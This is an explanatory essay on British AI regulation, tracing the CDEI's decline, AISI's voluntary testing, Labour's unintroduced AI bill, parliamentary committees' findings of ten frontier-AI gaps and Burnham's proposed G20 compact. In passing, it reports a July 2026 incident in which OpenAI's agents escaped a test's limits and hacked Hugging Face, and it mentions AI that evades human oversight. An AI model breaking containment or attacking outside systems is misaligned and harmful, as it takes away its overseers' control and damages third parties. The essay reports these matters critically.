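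Burnham's main demand was that people remain in control of AI. Clement-Jones had used similar words in 2018, when he told the Lords that AI should be "our servant not our master". But he was talking about designing systems that were ethical, accountable and understandable, whereas Burnham was worried about systems that might build their own successors.

Burnham also gave AISI the task of publishing proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting and offered its expertise to other governments, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services, but the statement did not give AISI's share.

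Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, but he did not announce a power to make them accept it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had already asked ministers in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data.

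## How much regulation followed, and what critics say

Critics of British AI policy say that since 2018 governments have promised leadership in safe AI but passed little binding law on it. They are right about frontier AI, since by early December 2026 no Act of Parliament required the developers of the most capable models to give AISI access, report serious incidents or hold back an unsafe release. The criticism is weaker for AI in general, because data protection, equality and online safety law already cover some uses. Theresa May also bears fairly little of the blame, because later governments made most of the decisions critics complain about.

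### Two versions of the charge

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wrote in a 2024 essay on British industrial policy that May's government adopted "more statist and interventionist rhetoric" but did not always intervene more in practice. Public investment stayed far below the median for OECD countries, and ministers let the Japanese group SoftBank buy the chip company ARM in a deal announced days after May took office. These examples concern investment and takeovers, so they do not show that May broke a promise to regulate AI. At Davos she had called for rules and standards without saying they would be law.

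On regulation, the essay criticises May's successors. It faults Rishi Sunak's government for refusing to give regulators new statutory powers in the 2023 white paper, and warns that AISI could end up providing voluntary services to large AI companies. In the institute's view, May's spending on AI was small but started bodies that mattered later, including the CDEI. Low funding and frequent changes of political direction then weakened them. Boris Johnson's government, for example, replaced her Industrial Strategy with a "Plan for Growth" in 2021.

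Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, criticised the white paper more directly in spring 2023, calling it "toothless exhortation" in PoliticsHome's *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*. Regulators would have to interpret a set of principles with no lead regulator and no new enforcement powers. He doubted that light rules at home would much help British companies with international ambitions, since they would have to follow EU and American standards anyway. He wanted risk-based rules for all sectors, with extra ones for fields such as financial services.

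Clement-Jones did not blame May, writing that policy had "started so well" in 2017 with the Hall and Pesenti review and the new AI bodies. His own committee had advised against blanket AI regulation in 2018, a year after the Royal Society gave similar advice, so May's ministers had good support for not legislating. But the committee had qualified its advice with the words "at this stage". Five years later Clement-Jones, its chair, thought that stage was over, and Sunak's ministers could not rely on the earlier advice so easily.

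The government replied that regulation already existed. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, told the Lords in December 2023 that all regulators could act on AI and were doing so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He named the CDEI among the central bodies supporting them. Three months earlier, the government had closed the CDEI's advisory board.

### The CDEI never got its statutory footing

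In June 2018 May's government promised to put the CDEI on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", to strengthen its independence and authority. By November the commitment had changed to legislating at "the earliest appropriate opportunity", if ministers could find parliamentary time.

Some delay was reasonable, because most people who answered the government's consultation did not want the centre to become a regulator, and many wanted a trial period before Parliament fixed its role. They also disagreed about what powers it needed, if any. But Research Professional News reported that in February 2019 the centre's chair, Roger Taylor, told a Commons committee that legislation would have to wait until at least 2020 because there was so little parliamentary time. Brexit was then dominating Parliament, and May left office that July without introducing a bill.

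When ministers announced the centre's board, Liam Byrne, then Labour's digital spokesman, had warned the Commons that a body that "simply writes voluntary codes" would not stop online hate speech, data breaches or unfair algorithms, according to UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). He also criticised its lack of a statutory basis.

Johnson's government dropped the promise on 10 September 2021, 12 days before it published the National AI Strategy. It told Parliament that the centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and that the centre would not have to report to Parliament separately from its department. The centre's main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. May is responsible for not legislating in her last year, but Johnson had a majority of 80 seats from December 2019, so a lack of votes does not explain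 his decision.

The centre did a good deal of work without a statute. It grew from three staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget rose from £2.5 million to £4.5 million, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Two year review* (2021). It completed the two reviews May's ministers had commissioned, on online targeting and bias in algorithms, and advised on the NHS contact-tracing app during the pandemic.

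### One recommendation, from 2020 to 2025

The bias review of November 2020 examined policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. It recommended requiring public bodies to publish information about algorithms that play a significant part in important decisions about people. Someone who loses a benefit because a computer flagged their claim, for instance, cannot easily challenge the system if they do not know it exists.

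A year later, according to Computer Weekly, the government published a voluntary transparency standard that gave public sector bodies a common way to describe the algorithms they used. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, a former member of the CDEI's advisory board complained that central government had not widely adopted the standard by 2023 and that the white paper had failed to promote it.

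In February 2024, more than three years after the CDEI's recommendation, ministers made the standard a requirement for central government departments. This was closer to what the CDEI had asked for, but the requirement was government policy, so a later minister could relax it without asking Parliament. Although May's government commissioned the review, its successors decided how much of the advice to accept.

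By then ministers were also dismantling the CDEI. They had brought it fully inside the technology department in 2023, and its advisory board closed on 9 September that year, less than two months before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. There was no public announcement. A former senior official told The Record that by the time the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing".

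The department replied that board members had served fixed terms and that it now wanted advice from a wider group, including some of them. The wider group would bring in more kinds of expertise, but the old board had been more independent. Its members had come through the standard public appointments process and kept minutes, whereas officials could now choose whom to consult on each project.

Ministers renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024, dropping "ethics" from its title, and divided up its work in January 2025. *Innovation*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025), listed where each part had gone. Algorithmic transparency went to the Government Digital Service, AI assurance to a unit promoting AI's economic opportunities, and research on public attitudes to a team working on digital inclusion. None of the work it listed went to AISI.

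### The laws that did apply

May's ministers said in 2018 that existing law provided "the essential foundations" for dealing with AI. Existing law did cover some uses of AI. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in areas such as employment and services, whether a manager or an algorithm makes the decision. Data protection law, which Parliament updated under May in 2018, limits how organisations use personal information and gives people some rights over automated decisions.

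Clement-Jones accepted part of this argument when he repeated his criticism in the Lords in July 2023. In Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he said equality law might cover bias and data protection law might cover data. But he said no law required AI systems in general to be transparent or explainable, and it was very unclear who was liable when they failed.

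The Online Safety Act 2023 is stronger evidence against the claim that May's agenda produced no binding law. It grew out of the online harms proposals that her ministers published in April 2019, although Parliament did not pass it until the third prime minister after her was in office. The Act put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of online safety and let it fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

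The CDEI also had some influence on the Act. Its review of online targeting recommended a regulator for the systems that choose what people see on social media, with powers to obtain information and audit algorithms. In 2021 the centre wrote that the government had adopted the spirit of these recommendations in its draft bill.

The Act applies to AI when, for example, a platform's algorithm recommends harmful posts or users share illegal images made with AI. It does not require developers to find out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or could escape its operators' control. That fits May's priorities at Davos, where she was more concerned about platforms than about AI.

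The Act's history also helps to explain why Sunak relied on voluntary agreements for AISI. Turning the online harms proposals into law took four and a half years, whereas AISI could start examining a model as soon as its developer agreed. In 2023 that was a strong argument for starting without statutory powers, but ministers could still have legislated while AISI worked.

### Labour's missing AI bill

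Labour promised to go further. Its 2024 manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, contained a similar commitment. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the same month that the government remained committed to AI legislation. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated this a year later, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high*.

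The Guardian reported in September 2026 that plans for the promised bill had lapsed under Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham's predecessor. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), confirmed that October that the government had not introduced it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers new powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet done so.

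Starmer's ministers had meanwhile returned to an argument much like the one May's officials had made in 2018. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the "vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). Some Conservatives still agreed, including Lord Harper, a former minister, who in June defended common principles for existing regulators and opposed a single AI regulator, as Parallel Parliament (2026) recorded. But Labour was responsible for its failure to deliver, because it had won an election promising something different for frontier AI and had a large majority.

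Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered a new reason for not legislating. He said at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that copies material without a licence risks a civil lawsuit from the owner, which is different from a ban on training.

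Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts over its image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even if copyright law worked as Narayan described, it would not address whether a foreign model was safe for British people to use.

Narayan sounded readier to legislate in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said "We will legislate wherever necessary", though he would not rely on "law alone". He recalled that early factory laws had done little for child workers until the government created inspectors in 1833. This is a good argument for giving the state expertise, as AISI does, but it also supports statutory powers, because Parliament had given those inspectors a legal right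 to enter the mills.

The measures announced that day mostly dealt with cyber defence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that government teams had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in public systems, and that ministers would extend the work. The proposals closest to AI regulation were less definite. Ministers would "explore" using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI that evaded human oversight, and would look at how companies could report near misses.

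### What the two committees found

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) disputed in detail the claim that existing law was enough. The MPs and peers found that many laws might apply to AI, but that together they were "patchy and confused". No single body coordinated the regulators. People often did not know that an AI system had affected them, and could struggle to get redress when it did.

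The committee also thought that AI developers were too free to pass legal responsibility to the organisations using their products. A council or small business may be unable to find faults in an AI system it buys, yet can still be liable for the harm they cause. This is a serious problem for a policy of regulating AI only where people use it. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that its 20 recommendations included duties on developers to look for and deal with risks, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

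The Commons business committee concentrated on frontier AI. Its chair was Liam Byrne, who had complained about the CDEI's weak legal basis eight years earlier. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's research but concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps:

- no agreed definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk
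- no statutory power for officials to examine models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models
- no required evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment
- weak safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and redress
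- too little protection for whistleblowers

Several of these gaps show the limits of AISI's voluntary agreements. A company can refuse access before release, keep an incident to itself or release a model that officials think is unsafe. The committee wanted ministers, answerable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about risk, but it did not want to replace AISI. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

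May's government can be held responsible for few of the ten. Her officials raised liability and a power to demand information in 2018, and her ministers left both unresolved. But they could hardly have written rules for the internal use of unreleased frontier models, which nobody in government was discussing at the time. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham governed after ChatGPT's release, when the case for such rules was much easier to see.

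### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham responded to AISI's warning on 30 November with a plan for an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
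- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne also listed incident reporting and independent checks as gaps. His committee wanted Parliament to address them in domestic law, as well as supporting a global convention. Burnham proposed seeking agreement abroad but announced no AI bill. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill requires organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and brings data centres under tougher security rules. It would make Britain harder to attack, but it is not a safety law for frontier AI developers.

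Burnham has a reasonable case for starting with the G20, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain cannot control what they do at home. But Parliament can set conditions for companies that offer services in Britain, as it did for foreign platforms in the Online Safety Act. An international agreement would also need a means of enforcement in each country, so Burnham may have to reconsider legislation even if he gets his compact.

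"Principles are not laws," the journalist Shehab Khan objected the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026). The timetable is another difficulty. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), G20 leaders are not due in Manchester until November 2027, almost a year after AISI's warning.
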